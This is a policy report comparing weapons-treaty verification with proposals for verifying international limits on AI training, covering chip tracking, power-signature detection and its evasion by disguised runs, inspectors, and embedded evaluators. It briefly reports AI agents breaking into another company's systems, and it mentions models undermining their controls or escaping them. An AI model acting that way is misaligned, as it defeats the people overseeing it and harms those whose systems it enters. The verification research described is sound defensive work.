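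A country can also learn about biological weapons by making them. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense (2025) describes American military planning for biological attacks up to 1969, and briefly afterwards, as comprehensive and based on the Pentagon's own up-to-date information. The United States still had a weapons programme then, and later depended more on finding out what others were doing.

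The other difficulty is time. INSS's *Defining the Palette of Biodeterrence Appreciating a Broader Toolkit*, from the US National Defense University, calls protection of this kind reactive. Even the best detectors may miss a new germ at first, and a treatment takes time to develop, make and give to people. The first Western approvals of a Covid-19 vaccine came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. That was extraordinarily fast, but would be far too slow against an attack that makes people ill within days.

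Good respirators, filtered air in buildings and quarantine would help even against a germ that nobody had seen before, so they are more like gas masks than vaccines are. But people must know when to put the respirators on. Soldiers can often see, smell or detect a gas attack as it happens, whereas a cloud of germs may go unnoticed until the first patients reach hospital. This may be why Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, give detection and attribution their own chapters in a plan for making the United States harder to attack. They treat attribution, or working out who was responsible, as a form of deterrence in itself.

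### The draft protocol and the growth of biodefence

After the Soviet and Iraqi programmes came to light, the parties to the convention tried to add inspectors. They negotiated from 1995 to 2001 and produced a draft protocol of about 200 pages. The draft would have required governments to declare their biodefence programmes and certain laboratories and vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited some declared sites at random and investigated others if a party raised a serious suspicion.

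In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave three main reasons: the protocol would not make it much easier to verify that countries were complying, would not deter countries that wanted biological weapons, and would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk.

The first two objections had some force. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the equipment and methods used to make a medicine can also make a weapon, so an observer cannot immediately tell which a laboratory is making. A laboratory can also remove evidence quickly. Supporters of the draft replied that even imperfect inspections would deter cheating, because a government hiding a weapons programme would need a cover story for every building and would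 risk exposure whenever one of its scientists talked to a visitor.

In biodefence, protection against specific germs can make inspection harder to accept, because an inspector who learns which vaccines are missing or ineffective also learns which germs would make the best weapons. Missile defence raises the same problem if observers could learn how to defeat it.

Later in 2001, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American politicians and news organisations, killing five people. The United States then bought enough smallpox vaccine for its whole population and installed air samplers in major cities, and in 2004 Congress set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy new medicines and vaccines. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, which would mean that the anthrax came from a programme meant to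 protect Americans. Ivins died before any trial, and a later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

### When defence looks like weapons work

On 4 September 2001, before the anthrax letters, the *New York Times* described three secret American projects. In the first, the CIA built and tested copies of a Soviet bomblet for spreading germs. In the second, a Pentagon agency built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available equipment and used it to produce a harmless substitute for anthrax. In the third, military intelligence planned to recreate the Obolensk strain to check whether the American vaccine worked against it.

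American officials said all three projects were defensive and legal. Each had a sensible purpose, since a defender has to know how an enemy's bomb spreads germs, how easily someone could build a factory unnoticed, and whether a vaccine works. But a weapons designer would want to know the same things. The bomblet was the hardest to justify, because the convention allows germs for protective purposes but has no such exception for devices designed to deliver them in war. If American satellites had found the same three projects in Russia, American officials would surely have suspected a weapons programme.

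The draft protocol would have obliged the United States to declare its biodefence programmes, though perhaps not every detail. Without inspectors, other governments have to judge such work by its secrecy and by what they already think of the country doing it. Vaccine research therefore casts at least as much doubt as missile defence does on the third premise of Reagan's argument, that the defence needs no inspection. Other countries can watch the flight tests that an interceptor needs before anyone can trust it, whereas a laboratory can test a vaccine against a new strain unobserved.

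### Masks and inspectors together

The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993 and in force since 1997, has the most intrusive inspections of any worldwide disarmament treaty. Yet chemical weapons should be the easiest case for replacing inspection with protection. Masks and suits work against many agents, the leading armies had good ones, and wearing them poses no obvious threat to anyone.

Part of the explanation is that an attacker can still gain from gas when the defenders have masks. An army that only fears a gas attack has to fight in suits that slow it down and exhaust it in hot weather. Masks also do little for civilians, as Iraq showed in 1988 when its gas attack killed several thousand people in the Kurdish town of Halabja. The new convention also banned possession, which gave inspectors something to look for, and chemical companies had agreed to inspections that protected their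 secrets, which made the terms acceptable to most governments. Governments may have chosen inspection partly because such terms were available, which counts slightly against reading the treaty as a judgment on masks.

Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents between them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) monitored the destruction of these stocks. The United States was the last to finish, in July 2023. The inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants, and made 241 such visits a year before the Covid-19 pandemic. Any member country can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site in another, but none has done so.

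The convention also lets countries make small amounts of the most dangerous agents to test masks and antidotes, but no country may hold more than a tonne of them in total for all permitted purposes. Each country may have one main small-scale facility for making these agents, and a second one for protective purposes that may make no more than 10 kilograms a year. Inspectors check both. A similar limit would be much less effective for germs, because a laboratory can grow a few frozen cells into a large stock within weeks.

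Inspectors have still missed chemical weapons. After Libya's government fell in 2011, its successors found mustard-gas shells that Muammar Gaddafi had never declared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led to American threats of air strikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later held its government responsible for another sarin attack in 2017. OPCW inspectors had been reporting gaps in Syria's declaration for years, but that did not stop its forces from using the weapons they had kept. In a statement to a UN committee, the United States (2025) welcomed the new Syrian government's help in finding and destroying the remaining weapons. It also accused Sudan of using chemical weapons in 2024, and Russia of repeatedly using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, in Ukraine.

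Russia finished destroying its declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, attackers in the English city of Salisbury used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against the former spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories, accusing them of helping to develop the Novichok and the poison it believes killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks*, 2026). A murder takes so little poison that inspectors who count tonnes will not find it. Masks would not have helped either, because the victims had no reason to wear them.

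These failures are serious but much smaller than Biopreparat, and nobody has found a secret chemical programme on that scale among the convention's members. Inspectors also oversaw the destruction of tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical agent.

### The biological talks in 2026

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention began discussing verification again after 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. In December 2025 the group failed to finish its report and scheduled three more weeks of meetings for 2026. By February there was a clear consensus that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group, on compliance and verification. CBW Events' *The BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the United States wanted the new group to consider only the articles that ban biological weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted a wider scope,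 and some wanted to include the convention's promises of scientific cooperation.

The two sides also disagreed about whether verification measures should be legally binding, and the United States raised the question again in August. By the end of that month's session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the report's text, at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). They had five working days left, on 7–11 December. Because the group decides by consensus, a single objection could still block the report. Even if the report is adopted, it would lead only to further talks, so inspections are years away at best.

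The United States had resisted verification for more than two decades, but in September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He gave no details. At an American event in Geneva that December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) points out that he mentioned verification only at the end and did not connect it to AI. Fluegel found experts divided on how useful AI would be, though none expected it to solve the problem alone.

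The most practical idea is to use AI to search declarations, scientific papers and commercial data for signs of a weapons programme. The Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests this as a way to learn more without sending inspectors into laboratories. By December 2025, a record 117 of the convention's 189 parties had submitted declarations for the year, so there is more to search than before. A system that tracked equipment orders might also have detected the germ factory in Nevada, which the Pentagon built partly to test whether anyone would notice it. It would have been less likely to detect Biopreparat, which belonged to a closed state economy and published little about its real work.

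AI could not settle accusations about secret work either. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, claimed that the United States and its allies were breaking the Biological Weapons Convention at more than 300 laboratories worldwide. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) notes that he offered no supporting documents. Russia had made similar charges about laboratories in Ukraine in 2022, and the UN Security Council voted against investigating them. An AI summary of everything the laboratories have published could not test Medvedev's accusation, because it concerns work he says they have kept secret.

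## What can be known about computing power and training runs without inspectors

The largest AI models are trained in data centres that use as much electricity as a town and are visible to satellites, whereas a laboratory that makes germ weapons can look like any other laboratory. An agreement to limit AI training would therefore have an advantage over the Biological Weapons Convention, though the size of that advantage depends on what the agreement limits.

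### Three things an agreement could limit

Governments could limit how many advanced chips each country or company holds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which a country could import the best AI chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of AI developers. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and auditors would track chips from owner to owner and check some at random. To verify such a limit, a government has to know how many chips the factories made, who has them and where they are.

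Governments could instead limit the size of a training run, counted in arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements. Four would ban runs above a fixed size, with limits that vary a thousandfold, from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A verifier who counts chips can estimate how large a run could be but can't tell whether one is happening, because the same chips can also do *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer users. The verifier therefore also has to find out what the chips are being used for.

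The most demanding limits are on what a model is trained to do or how it is trained. The evidence is in the code, the training data and the finished model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests, for example, that inspectors could enforce a limit on AI-generated training data by searching the data for AI-written text. Such reviews cover only chips that somebody already monitors, so they would miss a secret data centre.

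The conditions that made missile silos easy to watch give different answers for the building, the chip and the run:

| Condition | Large data centre | Chip | Training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Yes | No | Only through the building it needs |
| Distinctive | Mostly, from its cooling equipment | No | No |
| Slow to build | Yes, in the open | Yes, but inside a factory | No, if the chips are already in place |
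| Hard to move | Yes | No | No |
| Shows before it matters | Yes | Perhaps, in sales records | No |

Satellites can see a data centre but not the computation inside it, just as they can see a missile silo but not the warheads under the missile's nose cone. A government that builds a new data centre for a banned training run gives the other side a year or more of warning. If it uses a data centre that already serves customers lawfully, it can start the run without any change visible to satellites, and the warning time is at most the length of the run.

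### A run in chips and megawatts

The number of chips a run needs is the number of operations divided by the time available and by the useful speed of one chip:

N = C / (T × s)

Here *C* is the size of the run in operations, *T* its length in seconds and *s* the useful operations per chip per second. Nvidia's H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can do almost 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data, so a realistic value for *s* is 4 × 10^14. Each H100 uses about 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling. A run of 10^26 operations over 100 days then needs about 29,000 chips and 40 MW. A run of 10^24 operations over the same period needs about 290 chips and 0.4 MW.

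These figures are already out of date. Developers can now do much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles a chip's speed. Nvidia's later B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100 and uses about 2 kW on the same basis. The second and third rows of the table assume 8-bit numbers and half of each chip's maximum speed.

| Chip and method | 10^26 operations in 100 days | 10^24 operations in 100 days |
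|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 290 chips, 0.4 MW |
| H100, 8-bit | 11,700 chips, 16 MW | 117 chips, 0.16 MW |
| B200, 8-bit | 5,100 chips, 10 MW | 51 chips, 0.1 MW |

A drop from 40 MW to 10 MW matters because 10 MW is roughly where satellites stop detecting sites reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site of this size, with about 10,000 H100s, needs large cooling towers or chillers on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of very large commercial buildings have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so large cooling equipment on such a small building stands out. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

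The evidence for the 10 MW figure is thin. It comes mainly from one program for recognising data centres in satellite images, which found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that intelligence agencies may do better. Electricity records could help, but a 10 MW data centre's steady demand resembles that of a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and utilities in the suspected country would have to hand over the records.

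On these figures, a government without inspectors might notice a new site built for a 10^26 run, but probably not one built for a 10^24 run.

### How fast a threshold ages

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed falls about threefold a year. Suppose a dangerous ability needs 10^26 operations today. The table shows what it would need in later years, using the original H100 figures, and includes a sixfold yearly fall for comparison.

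| Years from now | Threefold fall each year | Sixfold fall each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 29,000 chips, 40 MW |
| 1 | 9,600 chips, 14 MW | 4,800 chips, 7 MW |
| 2 | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 800 chips, 1.1 MW |
| 3 | 1,070 chips, 1.5 MW | 134 chips, 0.2 MW |
| 4 | 360 chips, 0.5 MW | 22 chips, 0.03 MW |

The run drops below 10 MW after about 15 months with a threefold fall, or after about nine months with a sixfold fall. Faster chips would shorten both periods.

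The parties could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but they would then have many more buildings to watch. By one estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 are above 0.1 MW. Progress also comes in jumps. By another estimate, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven on its own. For this reason, Scher and colleagues want to ban much research into better training methods, which would give inspectors another activity to check.

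### Chips that nobody has located

Tracking AI chips may be easier than finding the data centers that use them. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips, and three firms make the special memory that AI chips need. Monitors at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new AI chip, although China is building its own supply chain. This would still be a form of inspection, because the monitors would have to be inside the factories.

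The chips already sold are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the world has 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for. The 29,000 chips in the example are less than 3% of that number. Epoch used public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments surely know more. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

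Chips usually stay in service for only a few years, so a secret stock loses value with age, as a hidden stock of missiles does. But better training methods make old chips more useful. If the number of operations needed for a training run falls to a third each year, then three years from now a thousand old chips will be able to do what 27,000 of them can do today.

### Six layers of verification

Few researchers who study how to verify AI agreements expect satellites to be enough. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research and 18 expert interviews to set out six largely independent ways to check how a country uses thousands of AI chips over several months. A verifier has to establish that declared work is what the operator claims and follows the rules, and that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centres.

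| Layer | What it could reveal | Readiness in 2025 | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Work that differs from the declaration, from the chip's own records | Some versions common, but not secure enough for this use | The other side may not trust the chip's maker, and old chips may need replacing |
| Network taps between chips | Data that does not fit the declared work | Needs development, though some versions would suit existing chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
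| Sensors for power and other physical signals | More computation than the declared work explains | Needs development, but would suit existing chips | Needs secure computers that both sides trust, to rerun some of the work |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation that staff know about, including a hidden site | Nearly ready | A small, loyal team may keep silent |
| Interviews with staff | Contradictions in what people say | Nearly ready | People may lie successfully |
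| National intelligence | Any violation, including a hidden site | In use | Hard to show to third parties, and of uncertain reach |

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement to these layers. Of the six, only national intelligence can work without the other side's cooperation.

If three independent layers each had a 30% chance of exposing a violation, together they would have a 66% chance. But the layers that depend on people are not fully independent. A government that chose a small team, watched its families and kept it in one place would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews. Even Biopreparat, with tens of thousands of staff, kept its real purpose secret for about fifteen years.

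The technical layers depend less on anyone's courage, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could evade them until researchers make substantial progress. They also designed the scheme for thousands of chips, so it does not cover a training run of 10^24 operations on 290 chips.

### Telling training from other work

Researchers made the most visible progress in 2026 on the sensor layer. About once a second, the chips in a large training run calculate together at high power and then exchange results at lower power, so the whole site's electricity demand rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Inference lacks this rhythm because users' requests arrive at random.

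In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a simple meter on a data centre's supply could detect the rhythm of a training run's power use. This rhythm drifts because one slow chip delays all the others, so they borrowed a method from sonar that follows a drifting signal. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1%. At that rate, a meter on a site where no training is taking place would raise about three false alarms a day.

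They then tried eight ways an operator might disguise a run, and only one worked well. It hid the training in up to 73% of the five-minute readings. But when the researchers combined the readings over a whole day, they still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs, with a false alarm rate of one in a thousand. In small experiments, the disguise also required about two to four times as much computation to get an equally good model. The extra computation takes more chips or more time, which makes the run easier to find by other means.

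These results are encouraging for a cheap device, but the data came from a model of a data centre, not a real one. The method also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm triggers it, and a training run without one might go undetected. Sensors closer to the chip detect more. Kimpson and colleagues report that another team reached 97% accuracy with a probe on a chip's power cables. A third team reached 98% with readings from the chips themselves, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest cases when the operator disguised the work. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) used measurements from one real Nvidia H200, including some with training hidden inside declared inference, but a data centre has thousands of chips.

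*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, in which the verifier records a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre, with the time of each transfer. A fingerprint is a short code that would change if the data changed, but it does not reveal the data. The operator may later have to show that its declared work would have produced exactly this traffic. This could expose undeclared work without giving the verifier a copy of the model, but it does not show whether the declared work is legal.

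All these tools need access to the site. Somebody has to install the meter or the network equipment, check that the operator has not tampered with it, and confirm that no second cable runs into the building. This is still inspection, but it is much less intrusive than giving a foreign officer the code and could make inspection easier to accept.

### Checking where the chips are

A chip could report its location, which would reduce the number of inspection visits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which the chip answers messages from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. Replies to several servers narrow its location to a region, which may be enough to show that the chip has left the country where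 its owner declared it.

Each chip signs its replies with a secret key. If the owner extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had built optional location software of this general kind for its customers. Such software may help a company find stolen chips, but a treaty partner could not rely on it, because the owner can decline to install it. Even a secure version would not show what a chip was computing.

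The key is only as safe as the hardware around it. Scher and Thiergart thought one proposal especially promising: to put a secure processor next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the enclosure. The processor could check the contents of the chip's memory against the declared work, or control which other chips the AI chip may connect to. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described methods for monitoring chips as proposed but unfinished, and were unsure whether devices outside the chip could make up for weak security inside it.

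### Inspectors in place of missing tools

Many of the technical tools that Scher and Thiergart examined for AI did not exist yet, but they found that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often do the same job. If chips cannot report their location securely, for example, inspectors can count them and install cameras to check that they are not moved. Governments could start at once, since this requires no new invention. However, it relies on the inspectors that Reagan hoped technology would make unnecessary.

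A data centre can also be wired so that it can serve users but is very inefficient at large training runs. Training on many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a model answering questions sends out little more than text. An operator could therefore divide its chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to read any code.

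Where training and inference both continue, an operator can account for its chips' time instead. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has a million chip-days in 100 days. On the original assumptions, a run of 10^25 operations takes about 290,000 chip-days. If inspectors can confirm what the chips were doing for 75% of the time, 250,000 chip-days remain unexplained, which is too few for the run. If better methods cut the operations needed to a third, training a model to the same ability takes about 96,000 chip-days, and the operator has to account for more than 90% of the time. Several data centres might also combine their unexplained time for one run, so inspectors have to add it up across all of them.

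These arrangements depend on governments letting the inspectors in. Scher and Thiergart assumed strong political support for an agreement, but letting foreign inspectors count chips at a military data centre would raise the same trade-off that stopped many earlier inspection schemes. Their argument does weaken the case for waiting for better sensors. A government that refuses inspectors until those sensors arrive would go without verification in the meantime, and would still have to admit someone to install them.

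### A treaty with inspectors in the building

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues shows how much checking a strict limit might need. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that expects human extinction if developers use present methods to build AI far more capable than humans. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, slightly fewer than were used to train some well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse.

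Each country would have to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a declared data centre within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about two years to complete a run of 10^24 operations, so clusters within the limit would be of little use for cheating. The parties would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Scher and colleagues believe that sites with 10,000 chips are relatively easy to find, but that those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. They admit that a limit of 16 would be hard to enforce.

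Once the chips were in declared data centres, inspectors at the site would monitor them continuously, with tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measured power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what their chips were doing, and the verifying body could rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If inspectors could not establish that the chips were doing only permitted work, the operator would have to switch them off, and the inspectors would confirm that they stayed off.

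The draft agreement puts inspectors inside data centres because inspectors at the gate, as under the INF Treaty, would not see a finished model being sent out over a cable or used on site. For sensitive sites, such as those of armed forces and intelligence agencies, it allows more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. This makes the agreement easier to accept but relaxes the checks at the places a rival would suspect most.

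Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments lack the political will for such an agreement. Their system is so intrusive mainly because they chose a low threshold, which they did because nobody knows how much computation produces a dangerous model. A treaty with a threshold of 10^26 operations would be far less intrusive, because the sites to monitor would be larger and fewer.

Even this draft relies on intelligence, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections to find undeclared chips. If a party hid a large cluster, continuous monitoring of the declared data centres would not reveal what the hidden cluster was doing.

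### Outside evaluators at the AI companies

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord in which six companies agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The steps in the accord are voluntary, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

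The case for such access is much like the case for inspecting a factory as well as its products. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model come too late, since some of the most serious problems arise during training or while a company uses the model internally. It cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, as an example.

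According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had begun work with employee-like access by 15 October and will publish its findings. Anthropic had already named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025.

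OpenAI's version is narrower. The company announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, studying whether its models try to undermine the controls on them. A team from another organisation, Transluce, will stay for six weeks. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest others, and OpenAI may withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*).

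Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to staff, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet Altman's promise, which seems right on the terms published so far.

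Some of those terms would be useful in a treaty. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removal weakens its conclusions. Treaty inspectors face the same problem when a host covers part of a weapon, and negotiators could learn from how the companies and evaluators settle their disputes. Baker and colleagues had recommended voluntary trials at companies to develop verification.

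The pledges are of little use, however, for checking limits on training. The company chooses its evaluators, negotiates what they may see and can decline to renew the arrangement. The evaluators test whether a model behaves safely, not whether the company has obeyed a limit on computation. They do not represent a rival government, and China would have no reason to treat a report by Apollo or METR as proof that the United States had no secret training run.

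## Whether protection against AI harms lowers the need to verify

If outsiders cannot find every secret training run, the parties to an AI agreement might instead try to make such runs less harmful. How well this works depends on the type of harm. A secretly trained model might help criminals shut down a hospital's computers or spread a disease. It might also give a rival government a military lead or escape its developers' control.

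### Repairing software before an attack

Protection looks most promising against cyberattack, because defenders can use the same kind of AI model as attackers and can start using it first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic*. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May.

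Repairs were much slower. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that by the same date Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers of open-source software, and only 97 of these, about 6%, had a confirmed fix. Six weeks is a short time to judge by, but Anthropic said that progress now depended on how fast people could check, disclose and patch the flaws. After a maintainer publishes a fix, every user still has to install it.

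The figures come mainly from Anthropic, which has an interest in them. The security researcher Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and objected that the company would not release details. The repair rate may also have improved since May. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic did not update its public list of disclosed flaws again until the project was almost five months old.

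A partly repaired network may be hardly safer than an unrepaired one. Suppose a network has 1,000 serious flaws and an attacker needs to find only one that is still unfixed. The table uses invented numbers to show the attacker's chance of success with two AI models. The weaker model has a 1% chance of finding each remaining flaw, and the stronger model has a 10% chance.

| Flaws fixed | Flaws left | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds |
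|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 940 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 1% | 10% |

Repairs therefore let a country tolerate a larger violation, but only when they are nearly complete. A country that has fixed 99% of its flaws might accept the risk from a secret run that produced the weaker model, but not one that produced the stronger model. The table overstates the risk if both sides' models tend to find the same flaws, because the defenders will already have fixed the ones an attacker is most likely to find.

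The secret model's lead over the defenders' own models therefore matters most. Defenders with an equally good model can find most of what an attacker would find, so they know roughly how exposed they are before anyone breaks the agreement. A strict limit on training could take this knowledge away. If one party secretly uses 10^26 operations while the others keep to a limit of 10^24, the others have no model they can use to learn what the new one can do. The parties could allow one larger run for defensive work, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows small amounts of nerve agent for testing masks, but they would have to inspect that run closely.

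Defensive work on software can also look like preparation for an attack. A list of thousands of unrepaired flaws is as useful for breaking into computers as for protecting them, and a rival cannot tell from outside which use a government intends. Sharing the list would reassure the rival only if the rival believed it was complete.

### Stopping an engineered disease

Someone who has designed a dangerous germ with AI still has to make it. Companies that produce DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. After the makers updated their software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to work. The team tested the designs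 only on computers, so nobody knows how many would have been harmful.

Better software helps only if companies use it properly, and American law did not require DNA companies to screen orders when the study appeared. In an authorised test in 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got 36 of 38 companies to send them disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. The test shows that outsiders can check this protection cheaply by placing orders and seeing what arrives. The third premise, that the defence needs no inspection, is therefore less of an obstacle for DNA screening than for missile defence.

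Screening DNA orders can stop a small group that has to buy its DNA, but it would not stop a government that had secretly trained a model and could make DNA in its own laboratories. A country protected by good screening can therefore worry less about a secret model leaking to terrorists, but has no reason to worry less about the government that trained it.

Disease surveillance, respirators and vaccines can help against either attacker, but surveillance warns only after people or animals have fallen ill. Genetic analysis published in 2025 suggests that H5N1 bird flu spread among American dairy cattle for about four months before officials confirmed it in March 2024. Doctors would probably notice a deadly human disease sooner, but a vaccine would still take many months after that.

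Analysts disagree about whether AI will help attackers more than defenders. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that attackers have the advantage in biology and against infrastructure. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Michael Mazarr replies that biology is too complex and unpredictable for even a very intelligent AI to master quickly. If Mazarr is right, defenders have more time, but neither side has measurements that would settle the dispute.

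A health ministry can count its respirators and time its response to ordinary influenza, but it cannot know how well the respirators or the response would work against a germ that nobody has designed yet unless its own scientists design one. Other governments may reasonably mistake such work for a weapons programme, as the American plan to recreate the Obolensk anthrax strain showed.

### Living with a rival's lead

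The designers of a missile interceptor know roughly how a missile flies. It is harder to say what would protect a country against a rival government with much better AI, because the rival might invent weapons that nobody has thought of, or it might simply become richer.

The threat of nuclear retaliation may already protect some countries from conquest, the worst case. The political scientist James Fearon argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Even with superior AI, an attacker would have to destroy or stop practically all of its victim's nuclear weapons, without a realistic test beforehand. The victim could use decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or choose its plans by tossing a coin. If missile defences became very good, the victim could smuggle small nuclear devices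 into the attacker's cities.

If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed state can tolerate a large violation by a rival without fearing invasion. That would be a strong reason to accept less verification, but the protection comes from threatening to destroy cities, not from a protective deployment. It is also unavailable to a country without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally, and it would not reassure a government that believed its rival was about to find a way round its deterrent. In another chapter, Karl Mueller argues that such beliefs can cause a war even if they are false.

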